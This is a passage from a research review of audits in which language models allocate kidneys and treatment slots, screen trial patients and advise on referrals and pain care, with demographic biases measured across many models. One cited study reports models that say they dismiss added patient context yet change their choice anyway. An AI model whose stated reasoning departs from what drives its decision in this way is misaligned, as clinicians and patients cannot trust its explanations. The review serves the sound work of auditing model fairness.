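If the prompt offers only Patient A and Patient B, the model also can't answer that both have an equal claim. Some models tend to pick whichever patient comes first, so careful researchers present each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first patient will then choose each group half the time, as it would on average if it chose at random.

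### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

*Inherent Bias in Large Language Models* (Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 simulated physicians who could save only one patient. The researchers wrote 13 questions and ran each 1,000 times, varying the race, gender, age, politics and sexual orientation of patients and physicians. All the patients had a similar chance of survival. The simulated physicians most often saved patients who resembled them. When the prompt didn't describe the physician, GPT-4 favoured white, male and young patients.

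The role-play makes most of these results hard to interpret. GPT-4 favoured Black and female patients when it played a Democrat, and white and male patients when it played a Republican. It may have been predicting how such doctors would behave rather than recommending a patient itself. The results for the physician with no description come closest to a recommendation.

Two years later, a newer OpenAI model showed the opposite tendency. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* covers 30,618 decisions by the chat version of GPT-5, all between patients with the same stated need, prognosis and expected benefit. After balancing for position, the researchers estimated that an Indigenous patient had an 80.7% chance of being chosen over a white patient. Black and Asian patients, women and non-binary people also had an advantage. A patient with a high-status job had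 a 30.5% chance of being chosen over an hourly or service worker. Hospital donors, people with connections to the institution and public figures also tended to be chosen less often.

The model did the opposite of human hospitals, which have often unfairly given donors and well-connected patients quicker care. It still failed to decide on clinical need, because two patients with the same need should each be chosen about half the time. The racial preference matches the triage results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which rated Black patients as more urgent than white ones. The evidence that OpenAI's models changed direction after GPT-4 is weaker, because the 2024 test used different prompts as well as an older model.

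### Fourteen choices about a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had faced the same decisions in earlier experiments. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two DeepSeek models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt explained that whoever missed out would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. It gave each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. In nine of the 14 scenarios, the patients differed in only one of these, and in the other five they differed in two or three. Each model went through all 14 scenarios 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

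Most people favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and the models generally did the same. They disagreed about dependents. For five of the scenarios, the table gives the percentage of runs in which each of five models chose the first patient described.

| First patient, and the alternative | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
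| Aged 18, against aged 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No drinks a day, against one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two dependents, against one | 100 | 8 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Two dependents and two drinks, against one of each | 100 | 2 | 80 | 82 | 0 |
| Aged 18 with no dependents, against aged 32 with two | 100 | 80 | 65 | 3 | 97 |

In the last scenario, GPT-4o always gave the kidney to the 18-year-old, and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always gave it to the parent. A hospital using only one of these models would see consistent answers and no sign that the question was contested.

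People's answers varied much more than the models' did. Across the 14 scenarios, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority. For each model, the corresponding figure is the share of answers that differed from its own usual choice, which ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure a model's consistency, not its agreement with people or other models. Llama had the lowest figure even though it always chose the opposite answer to GPT-4o's in the fourth scenario.

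A single person asked 60 times might be just as consistent as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would put case after case to one system, so patients would face the spread of that system's answers. An older patient or a heavier drinker who wins some of the time when many people make the decisions could lose every time if one model made them all.

#### Which trait comes first

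A second experiment tested how models rank the traits against each other. It used eight patient profiles, each combining an age (30 or 70), a drinking habit (one drink a month or five a day) and a state of health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission). Each model compared all 28 pairs of profiles, as 289 people had done before. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, such as choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models favored the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B favored the lighter drinker regardless of age or health.

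Some of these rankings depended on the test set-up. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when the conversation included their earlier answers, but age ahead of drinking when each pair appeared in a fresh conversation. Claude also chose the patient with two dependents over the patient with one in only 8% of the runs in the table, but in seven of ten runs with its randomness setting at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferences in the 14 scenarios when Dickerson and colleagues removed the history, shuffled the questions or swapped the patients' positions.

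The models disagreed with people most clearly in cases chosen to be controversial. When one patient was better on every criterion, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models made the same choice. When the criteria conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. The American rules for allocating kidneys include both years gained and waiting time. Working hours don't belong in a decision about clinical need, and counting them rewards social usefulness.

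### What fine-tuning on human decisions changed

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models' choices more like people's by fine-tuning the models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used decisions from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four smaller open models on 30 decisions per person, 3,960 in all, and tested how well the models predicted the remaining ten.

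| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

The gains are large, given that guessing between two patients would be right half the time. But a decision tree, a much simpler method that fits a short chain of yes-or-no rules to the same data, did about as well as the best of the four models, scoring 78% with two options and 64% with three. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the models how the population weighs age, drinking and dependents on average, which a few rules can capture.

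Training was less successful at teaching the models when to flip a coin. None of the four chose the coin flip before training, and all of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also didn't flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

Showing a model 20 of one person's decisions in the prompt, instead of training it, hardly helped it predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while a decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 77%. Where training does work, it reproduces the choices of a particular group of people. This doesn't settle whether an allocator should copy those choices, especially if those people penalise drinkers for reasons unrelated to their prognosis.

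### Responsible for the illness, but equally entitled to the organ

Hosseini and colleagues tested for that kind of penalty directly. They ran 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. Some scenarios about responsibility also included poor diet as a harmful behaviour.

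The models and the human participants rated patients' responsibility for the behaviour almost the same, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models held patients slightly less responsible than people did for the kidney failure itself (3.76 versus 3.94).

For the allocation question, the researchers removed the medical consequences of the behaviour from the case. Patient B had given it up after the diagnosis, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects as Patient A. People and models could choose Patient A, Patient B or a random decision. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B. The models chose the random decision in 82.6% of trials.

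The models' view of fairness matched their choices. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, they averaged 5.6 out of 7, where 7 is strong agreement, while people averaged 3.9. A rule of clinical need gives the same answer as the models did, because the two patients had equal needs and prospects and differed only in blame, so it was the majority of people who departed from clinical need.

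This agreement may partly reflect an effort to stay consistent, because the models made the allocation first and then rated its fairness in the same conversation. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by putting every question in a separate conversation. Random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, while the ratings showed no general shift. The models' choices still agreed with their stated principle, but were less firm than they had appeared in the long conversation.

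Some models differed from the averages. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never randomised. GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient A about half the time and Patient B in roughly 20% of trials, which almost no person did. Nearly all the models rated a decision based on behaviour as unfair, so any gap between stated principle and actual allocation is most likely in models like these two.

#### What extended reasoning did

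Extended reasoning made the models judge Patient B more harshly but no less willing to give Patient B an equal chance. Across the seven models tested with and without it, it raised ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the disease by 0.36 points out of 5, and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56. Random decisions rose from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of that rise came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose choices of Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini, whose choices of Patient A fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose Patient A in 5% of trials or fewer in either mode, which left little room for change.

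Hosseini and colleagues also examined the written reasoning or explanations from five configurations. In trials where the model had rated Patient B as highly responsible and still randomised, 97% of the texts acknowledged that responsibility and then cited fairness. They sorted the texts mainly by keyword, and a text defending a random decision is almost certain to mention fairness, so the acknowledgement of responsibility is more informative than the mention of fairness.

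#### When behaviour does count

The models were more willing to consider behaviour when they could treat it as something other than a matter of blame. What Patient B had known about the risks made a large difference to the models' choices but little difference to people's. The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when both patients had known about the risks, but in only 7.5% when neither had known or could easily have found out. This makes the models more lenient towards patients from places with poor health information, which would affect who benefits if a hospital used them to allocate organs or treatment.

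Medical relevance changed a few models' choices. In the hip replacement version, smoking hadn't caused the patients' arthritis, but the prompt described it as a risk for wound healing and infection. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning had randomised in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip trials. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also without extended reasoning, chose the non-smoker in 33% of the kidney trials and 73% of the hip trials. Most other models kept randomising, so the average difference between the three treatments wasn't significant.

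### Why one study found few coin flips and the other many

Dickerson and colleagues also offered a third option, "Flip a coin", in their 14 kidney scenarios, but their models hardly ever chose it. People chose it far more often in nearly all of the scenarios. The models' results need to be reconciled with those of a later study, in which most models randomised, because three of the four researchers ran both.

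The wording of the third option explains little of the difference between the two studies. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and models still rarely chose them. Hosseini and colleagues varied the wording for five of their 12 models, which took the third option in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin". The rate fell to 59.1% for "decline to choose", which gives neither patient a fair chance at the kidney.

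Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the patients differed. In the earlier scenarios, the patients differed in traits such as age and number of dependents, which a model could treat as legitimate reasons to prefer one of them. In the later ones, they differed only in past behaviour, and the prompt ruled out any effect of that behaviour on their prospects.

Even the older models in the earlier study by Dickerson and colleagues were sometimes unwilling to choose between patients based on drinking alone. When the researchers put each scenario in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two of the three cases where only drinking differed. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one of them.

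The conversation history may explain part of the rest. Removing it made coin flips slightly more common in the earlier study and random decisions less common in the later one. Both changes would make sense if models tend to repeat the kind of answer they gave before. The 14 scenarios began with an easy choice between an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old, which could have led models to keep picking a patient in later scenarios.

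The age of the models is harder to rule out as an explanation. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both studies, and the most capable models in the later study randomised most. In the runs that Hosseini and colleagues used to study reasoning, the frontier configurations randomised in 98% of trials and the lightweight ones in 72%. A direct test would give the newer models the original 14 scenarios, with the coin flip. If they still chose the 18-year-old every time, the difference between the patients would be the main explanation.

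### What one sentence about a patient's life can change

The scenarios so far gave the model all its information at once. In a hospital, details often arrive after a first recommendation, as staff complete a record or add a note. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether a late detail with no clinical content would change a recommendation.

The researchers instructed the model to be "evidence-based, defensible, and focused on relevant clinical considerations", such as treatment success, expected outcomes and severity. The model then read about two patients with the same condition. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and an 82.5% chance for Person B. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure that counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. The expected benefit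 was 0.85 × 20 = 17 QALYs for Person A and 0.825 × 20 = 16.5 for Person B, a difference equal to half a year in full health.

In the first step, the model divided a probability of 1 between the two patients, and whoever got more became its recommendation. In the second step, it answered the same question after reading a short addition, such as "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." Gibson and colleagues measured the shift as

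shift = p₂ − p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gave Person B before and after the addition. They also counted a flip whenever Person B went from 0.5 or less to more than 0.5.

The experiment tested eight added details on four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5): caregiving, parenthood, income, minority background, sex, age, military service and being "first-generation". In some runs the models only decided who went first, while in others they allocated the last treatment slot. In half of the runs, Person B's chance of success was even lower, at 78.75%, which widened the gap to 1.25 QALYs.

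#### With the first answer in view

When the second question continued the same conversation, GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to Person B in 81% of runs after learning that Person B was a caregiver. It did so in 64% of runs when Person B had a lower income and 45% when Person B came from a minority background. GPT-5.2 switched in at most 20% of runs in any condition.

Flip rates alone can mislead because a model that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as flipping, while one that moves from 0.20 to 0.45 doesn't. DeepSeek had the largest average shift of any model after the caregiver sentence, but it flipped in only 19% of runs because it often started well below 0.5.

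For GPT-5-mini, the caregiver and income sentences often outweighed a clinical gap of half a healthy year of expected benefit, and sometimes a gap of 1.25 years. In exploratory runs with gaps of 2.5 and 5 years, models seldom switched their choice. One sentence about a patient's life could therefore decide who got the treatment slot when the patients' prospects were close, but it rarely did when the medical difference was large.

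Sex produced no meaningful shift in any of the four models. Describing Person B as an older adult tended to make the models more likely to choose Person A. The wording of the added description also mattered. When it called Person B's background "disadvantaged" or "marginalized", or said that the caregiver had significant family responsibilities, GPT-5-mini switched its choice in more than 88% of runs for each of the three traits.

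#### With the first answer out of view

Gibson and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini the same facts in a fresh conversation that included the extra sentence from the start. The model's preference nearly disappeared. The caregiver and income sentences each raised its rate of recommending Person B by 2.5 percentage points, and the minority sentence raised it by 5. These runs used the lower stakes and the smaller clinical gap, where the researchers expected the largest effect.

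Of the 32 combinations of model and trait, 16 showed a statistically significant difference between the two set-ups, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In 11 of the 16, the shift towards Person B was larger when the model's first answer was visible. Four of the five exceptions came from DeepSeek, which seemed less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible.

Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models read too much into being asked again, since someone who repeats a question and adds a fact presumably thinks the fact matters. In their controls, repeating the question word for word, stating that there was no new clinical information, or adding that one patient had an odd case number produced no systematic shift. The models were therefore responding to the descriptions of the patients, though three of the four often responded more strongly when the description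 came as an update. Swapping the descriptions made GPT-5-mini shift towards Person A in all 32 conditions, so the effect didn't come from a preference for the second patient. The other three models reversed less reliably, in 13 to 23 of the 32 conditions.

*Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* (2026) describes a similar problem in moral choices more generally. Models that seem neutral without added context can be easier to push in one direction than the other. Some explicitly dismiss the added context but change their choice anyway.

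There is some case for counting caregiving, since some theories of allocation reward a patient's usefulness to others. But the prompt asked for clinical considerations, and a hospital that gave the same instruction would expect the model to follow it. In small follow-up tests under the conditions most likely to cause a shift, however, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift on caregiving or income, and GPT-5.4-mini showed only a slight one on caregiving. These tests did not cover minority background or the other traits.

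### How much of this concerns race and sex?

Two of the best-known kidney studies never mention race or sex, so they can't show whether a model treats Black and white patients, or women and men, differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), which does mention these traits, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini either choose one candidate for a kidney or rank the whole waiting list. The researchers compared each group's share of the kidneys with its share of the candidates. Without full medical information, GPT and Claude chose women disproportionately often, while Gemini chose men disproportionately often. The choices were closer to proportional for both sexes when the models had full medical information.

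| Study | Race or sex? | Other traits | Clinical prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Both | Age, politics, sexual orientation | Similar |
| *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* | Both | Job, donor status, connections, age | Identical |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* | Both | Medical details, shown or hidden | Varied |
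| Gibson and colleagues | Both | Caregiving, parenthood, income, age | Person B slightly worse |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Neither | Age, drinking, dependents, health | Varied |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Neither | Past behaviour, knowledge of risks | Equal in the kidney allocation |

The four studies that vary race or sex suggest that identity matters most when little else distinguishes the patients. The GPT-5 audit made the patients clinically identical and found large preferences. In the waiting-list study, the imbalance between men and women grew when the medical details were removed. Gibson and colleagues gave one patient a small clinical advantage, told the model to focus on clinical factors, and found no effect of sex. This pattern is only suggestive because the studies also used different models and prompts. Gibson and colleagues also found an effect of minority background in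 GPT-5-mini, despite the clinical difference.

If the pattern is real, the risk is greatest for patients whose medical cases are close, such as two borderline candidates for a transplant list. Summaries that leave out medical detail would create more close cases.

### Other organs and intensive care

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of language models allocating livers or ventilators. The kidney results may not carry over, since dialysis can keep a patient alive for years, while someone who needs a ventilator may die within hours without one.

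*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes an intensive-care dilemma in which models and people rated the morality of several options. Both found doing nothing unacceptable, and the models rated moving badly injured patients into intensive care as more acceptable than using a patient's organs to save others. The dilemma compared courses of action, so it does not show whether a patient's identity would have changed the ratings.

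The nearest evidence on ventilators comes from a system that learned to allocate them by trial and error, rather than from a language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023) simulated shortages and compared this system with several existing triage protocols. Among those protocols, only a lottery gave racial and ethnic groups nearly equal access, and the others favoured some groups. Versions of the learning system trained for fairness came close to the lottery's equality and saved more lives. An auditor who tests a language model on ventilator allocation should therefore also run the hospital's current protocol on the same patients, because it may already favour some groups.

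## Are patients treated alike in trial screening and treatment advice?

Language models judge whether a patient meets a clinical trial's written criteria in nearly the same way whoever the patient is. Their answers to less clear-cut questions, such as whether the patient would keep appointments, vary much more, especially for homeless patients. In treatment advice, pain ratings barely change with race or sex, while referrals for mental health care change a lot with homelessness and gender identity. Several of these results fit the idea that differences widen where the rules leave more to discretion, but the pain results do not, and the choice of label, scale and model matters at least as much.

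### How a model screens a patient for a trial

A screening model typically checks the patient's record against the trial's criteria one at a time, deciding whether the patient meets each criterion, doesn't meet it, or can't be judged from the record. A diabetes trial might admit adults under 75 with high blood sugar and exclude anyone who takes insulin, so the model has to find the patient's age, a test result and a list of medications. The patient is eligible if they meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) reduces this rule to simple set operations.

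When staff use their discretion over whom to approach, they make a separate judgment about whether the patient seems a good candidate, likely to take the drug, attend visits and stay until the end. A model can make the same judgment if the prompt asks for an overall view of the patient or a ranking of candidates.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening*, the largest audit of trial screening, covers both trial screening and treatment advice. It appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in the medical informatics journal JAMIA in 2026. The researchers used the protocols of 58 American trials. For each protocol, they created 15 patient vignettes, which physicians checked, and wrote each vignette in 34 versions, one with no identity label and 33 with labels covering gender, race, income, housing, employment and sexual orientation. Nine models produced more than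 5.3 million ratings.

Most labels changed the eligibility score, which runs from 1 to 5, by less than 0.05. The researchers had decided to treat any change under 0.10 as trivial, and only homelessness had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.121. This is equivalent to lowering the score by one point in about 12 of every 100 cases.

Homelessness lowered the ratings of adherence by 0.595 and of resources by 0.715, five to six times as much. Labels had smaller effects on ratings of the patient's trust and attitude, and almost no effect on ratings of the balance of risk and benefit. The researchers concluded that models reason consistently when applying fixed criteria but otherwise reproduce the inequities in their training data.

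That conclusion leaves out a difference between the questions. Homelessness is almost irrelevant to whether a patient's blood sugar is high enough for a trial, but it is considerable evidence about the patient's resources. Someone without an address or a reliable phone has a harder time taking part, so the label justifies some of the drop in the resources score. The adherence score is more troubling because it is a prediction of the patient's behavior based on their housing.

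#### How a soft judgment could decide who gets a call

The harm depends on how a hospital uses such ratings. Staff could respond to a low resources score by offering the patient a taxi and a phone, or by keeping the patient off the list.

Suppose 100 patients are eligible for a trial and staff have time to call 30. Their screening tool ranks patients by the average of three scores: eligibility, adherence and resources. Compared with an otherwise identical patient, a homeless patient would lose

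(0.121 + 0.595 + 0.715) / 3 ≈ 0.48 points

If the 100 averages were spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, that would move a patient down 48 places. A patient who would have ranked 20th would rank 68th and never hear about the trial. The tool would probably still list the patient as eligible, so an auditor who checked only the eligibility verdicts would find little wrong. The published study measured ratings, not recruitment, so it can't show how often this happens in the hospitals that have begun to use trial-matching tools.

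#### What the 2024 study measured

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024) found less reassuring results for trial matching in an earlier study, *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*. They added labels such as race, sex, low income and disability to patients' notes and had models rank trials for each patient. They scored the top ten trials on each list from 0 to 100%, giving more credit when suitable trials were nearer the top. Llama 3 8B scored 68.8% without a label, 67.7% when the patient was labelled Native American and 72.6% when the patient was labelled Asian.

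GPT-4 scored 71.4% with no label, 70.3% for unemployed patients and 85.7% for LGBT+ patients, though Ji and colleagues describe it as the most stable model. They treat such variation as a sign of inequity, but scores rose as well as fell, and an irrelevant label has no obvious way to improve a ranking. The differences could come from the labels or from ordinary variation between runs, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

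Training models to ignore the labels had mixed success. The range of Llama 3's scores for different races narrowed from 67.7–72.6% to 69.9–70.6%, but its score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%.

The later study doesn't overturn these results, because it measured how models rate one patient against one protocol, not how they rank many trials for one patient. Rankings are much more sensitive to tiny changes, since two trials with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. Models can therefore judge criteria consistently and still produce an unstable ranking. The later study did show that criterion judgments are stable, using newer models and a far larger set of cases.

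### Referrals for mental health care vary most, in both directions

In the early triage audits from Mount Sinai, identity labels changed mental health recommendations more than any other recommendations. Later audits of particular specialties mostly found the same, but the direction of the change differed between audits.

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 100 invented clinic cases in 34 versions. The questions were whether the bowel complaint was functional (with no visible disease behind it), whether the patient needed more tests, whether to do an endoscopy, and whether to refer the patient for mental health care. Answers differed between patient groups mainly on mental health referral. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabelled patients,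 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients, odds 1.63 times as high would mean referring 29% of Black homeless patients.

OpenEvidence, a product that grounds its answers in the medical literature and that tens of thousands of American physicians use daily, showed a much larger gap. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a 2026 audit of 100 emergency cases, found that its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across 20 sociodemographic labels. But it recommended mental health screening in 78–87% of responses about homeless patients, 47% of those about Black transgender women and 9% of those about patients with no label. Homelessness and mental illness often occur together, so a careful doctor might screen homeless patients somewhat more often,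 but it is hard to see how that could justify rates this high regardless of why the patients came in.

In cases of dizziness, the gap was reversed. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, asked 12 models five yes-or-no questions and repeated every combination ten times. Homeless patients were 7.7 percentage points less likely than unlabelled patients to get a mental health referral, and Black transgender women were 12.2 points less likely. The gaps shrank as the vignette pointed more clearly to a diagnosis.

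The gastroenterology and dizziness studies share researchers and much of their design, so the way they labelled patients probably doesn't explain the reversal. They differed in the complaint, the models and the wording of the question, any of which could explain it. A hospital can't assume a model will over-refer homeless patients just because another model did, or because the same model did in a different clinic.

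### Where to send patients, and how to nurse them

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 teaching cases. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance in all 32 combinations, with 25 runs of each. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gap was 1.1 points for ethnic minorities and 0.8 points for people with low incomes. Recommendations for advanced imaging did not differ significantly for any group.

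Liu and colleagues read the referrals as a possible refusal to treat patients who might not pay. The referrals could also have been meant to find them cheaper care, and the rates alone don't show which explanation is right. The insurance gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, but it came mainly from Qwen. The models also agreed slightly more with statements supporting pain treatment when the patient was male, by 0.13 points out of 5 in one case and 0.17 in another.

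In diagnosis, the changes had no consistent direction, but some were large. In one panic attack case, Qwen included the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.3% of runs when the patient had little education and in 30.8% when the patient had been to university.

Nursing plans are harder to score because a plan can be worse in one respect and better in another. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient becomes angry and insults the nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and whether the patient lived in an urban or rural area. Compared with plans for middle-aged patients, plans for patients over 65 were 33% more likely to mention pain and medication and 62% more likely to mention family support. Plans for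 low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the surroundings.

Two senior nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher on completeness and 0.18 points higher on ease of application than plans for middle-income patients. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher on safety than plans for women, the largest gap in the ratings.

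Bai and colleagues conclude that plans for socially advantaged patients were less safe, but their evidence is a gap of 0.09 points between urban and rural patients. Income made no significant difference to safety, and men's plans scored higher than women's. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model writes shorter and more directive plans for poorer patients, which nurses may find easier to use, although such plans may explain less and leave the patient fewer choices. The study tested only one model and one scenario, in which a patient shouts at a nurse, so it can't show whether any of this holds in other situations.

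### Pain treatment: stable by race and sex, less so by housing

Discretion should do the most harm in pain treatment, because no test measures pain. Human clinicians have long given Black patients less pain relief than white patients. If models had learned to do the same, the disparity should appear in their advice on pain treatment.

Older models treated patients slightly differently by race and sex. When researchers tested GPT-3 on a set of cases called Q-Pain in 2021, its probability of denying treatment was highest for Black women, at 26.6%, compared with 24.8% for white men. Later models seem not to show this pattern. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race or sex.

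The most thorough test so far had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, with and without extended reasoning, on six cases of their own. They also ran most of the configurations on 50 cases from Q-Pain. Each patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. In half of the design, the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. In the other half, only the name (and, in Q-Pain, the pronouns) suggested them, in case explicit labels made the models less likely to show bias.

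None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Young and Matthews also tested how large a difference the data could rule out. For pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out differences much above a quarter of a point out of 10. For the decision to offer an opioid, they could rule out only differences above about 16 percentage points, so a gap that would matter to patients is still possible. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within single configurations, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered them an opioid about ten percentage points more often.

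Responses varied far more between models than between patients, so a hospital's choice of model would affect a patient's prescription much more than the patient's race would. The same white man got the higher dose in 6% of responses from Gemma 3 12B and 93% from Llama 3.2 3B.

Homelessness had a larger effect. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 34 versions of each of 1,000 acute pain cases, half of them in patients with cancer. The average pain scores were almost identical across groups. However, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, which the models could have repeated, so this is weaker evidence of fairness. Young and Matthews found in a pilot that four smaller models repeated such a rating in 61–100% of responses, so they removed it from their main test.

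The models rated homeless patients as less likely to follow treatment, at 4.66 out of 10 against 7.39 for unlabelled patients in the cases without cancer. They also rated them as more likely to become addicted, yet recommended opioids to them slightly more often, at 41% against 38%. Low-income patients also got higher risk scores, but fewer opioids. Unfavourable ratings therefore don't always lead to less treatment, which is a reason for caution about the trial-screening result. The adherence ratings there could keep homeless patients out of trials, but only if a step in the screening process uses them.

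*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases, with the patient's race left out, implied or given as African American. The models diagnosed each patient and proposed treatment, and two psychologists scored the answers for bias from 0 to 3. The models more often proposed inferior treatment when race was stated or implied, while most of the scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or below, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. Ten cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the scores are two readers' judgments of bias, which makes them hard to compare with a difference in prescribing rates.

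### Does discretion explain the differences?

If discretion widens differences in how patients are treated, models should treat patients alike where a written rule determines the answer, and less alike where no rule does. The table lists the main audits' findings.

| Audit | Small or no difference | Larger difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* | Eligibility, risk and benefit | Adherence and resources, lower for homeless patients |
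| Levartovsky and colleagues | Tests, endoscopy | Mental health referral, higher for homeless patients |
| *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* | Triage, tests, treatment | Mental health screening, higher for homeless patients |
| Tessler and colleagues | Brain imaging | Mental health referral, lower for homeless patients |
| Liu and colleagues | Advanced imaging | Referral elsewhere, higher for uninsured patients |
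| Omar and colleagues | Pain scores | Expected compliance, lower for homeless patients |
| Young and Matthews | Pain scores, opioids | None after full correction |

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The trial-screening study is the strongest support because it changed only the question and kept the patients, labels and models the same. The dizziness study found that gaps shrink as the clinical picture gets clearer, which leaves less to judgment.

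The pain studies fit poorly with the idea that discretion leaves room for bias. Whether to offer an opioid, and how much, is highly discretionary, yet race and sex made little difference. Omar and colleagues included cancer partly to test this idea, since guidelines for cancer pain are firmer and should leave less room for bias. The result depends on how the gaps are measured. In their statistical model, which uses odds, most gaps narrowed somewhat in cancer cases. In percentage points, the gap between Black homeless patients and unlabelled ones widened, from 3.3 points (41.0% against 37.7%) to 5.3 points (84.8% against 79.5%).

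Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, directly varied the number of options. They gave four models ten Q-Pain cases about patients recovering from surgery, first with a choice between a one-week and a four-week supply of an opioid, then with two weeks and "none of the above" added. The clinical expert who wrote the cases had chosen one week every time. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert in 86% of answers with two options and 59% with four, and GPT-4.1-mini's agreement fell from 100% to 68%. The wider choice changed the prescriptions considerably, but in a larger set of cases with added risk factors, differences in dose by race and sex stayed small in all but one configuration.

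#### Labels, scales and models

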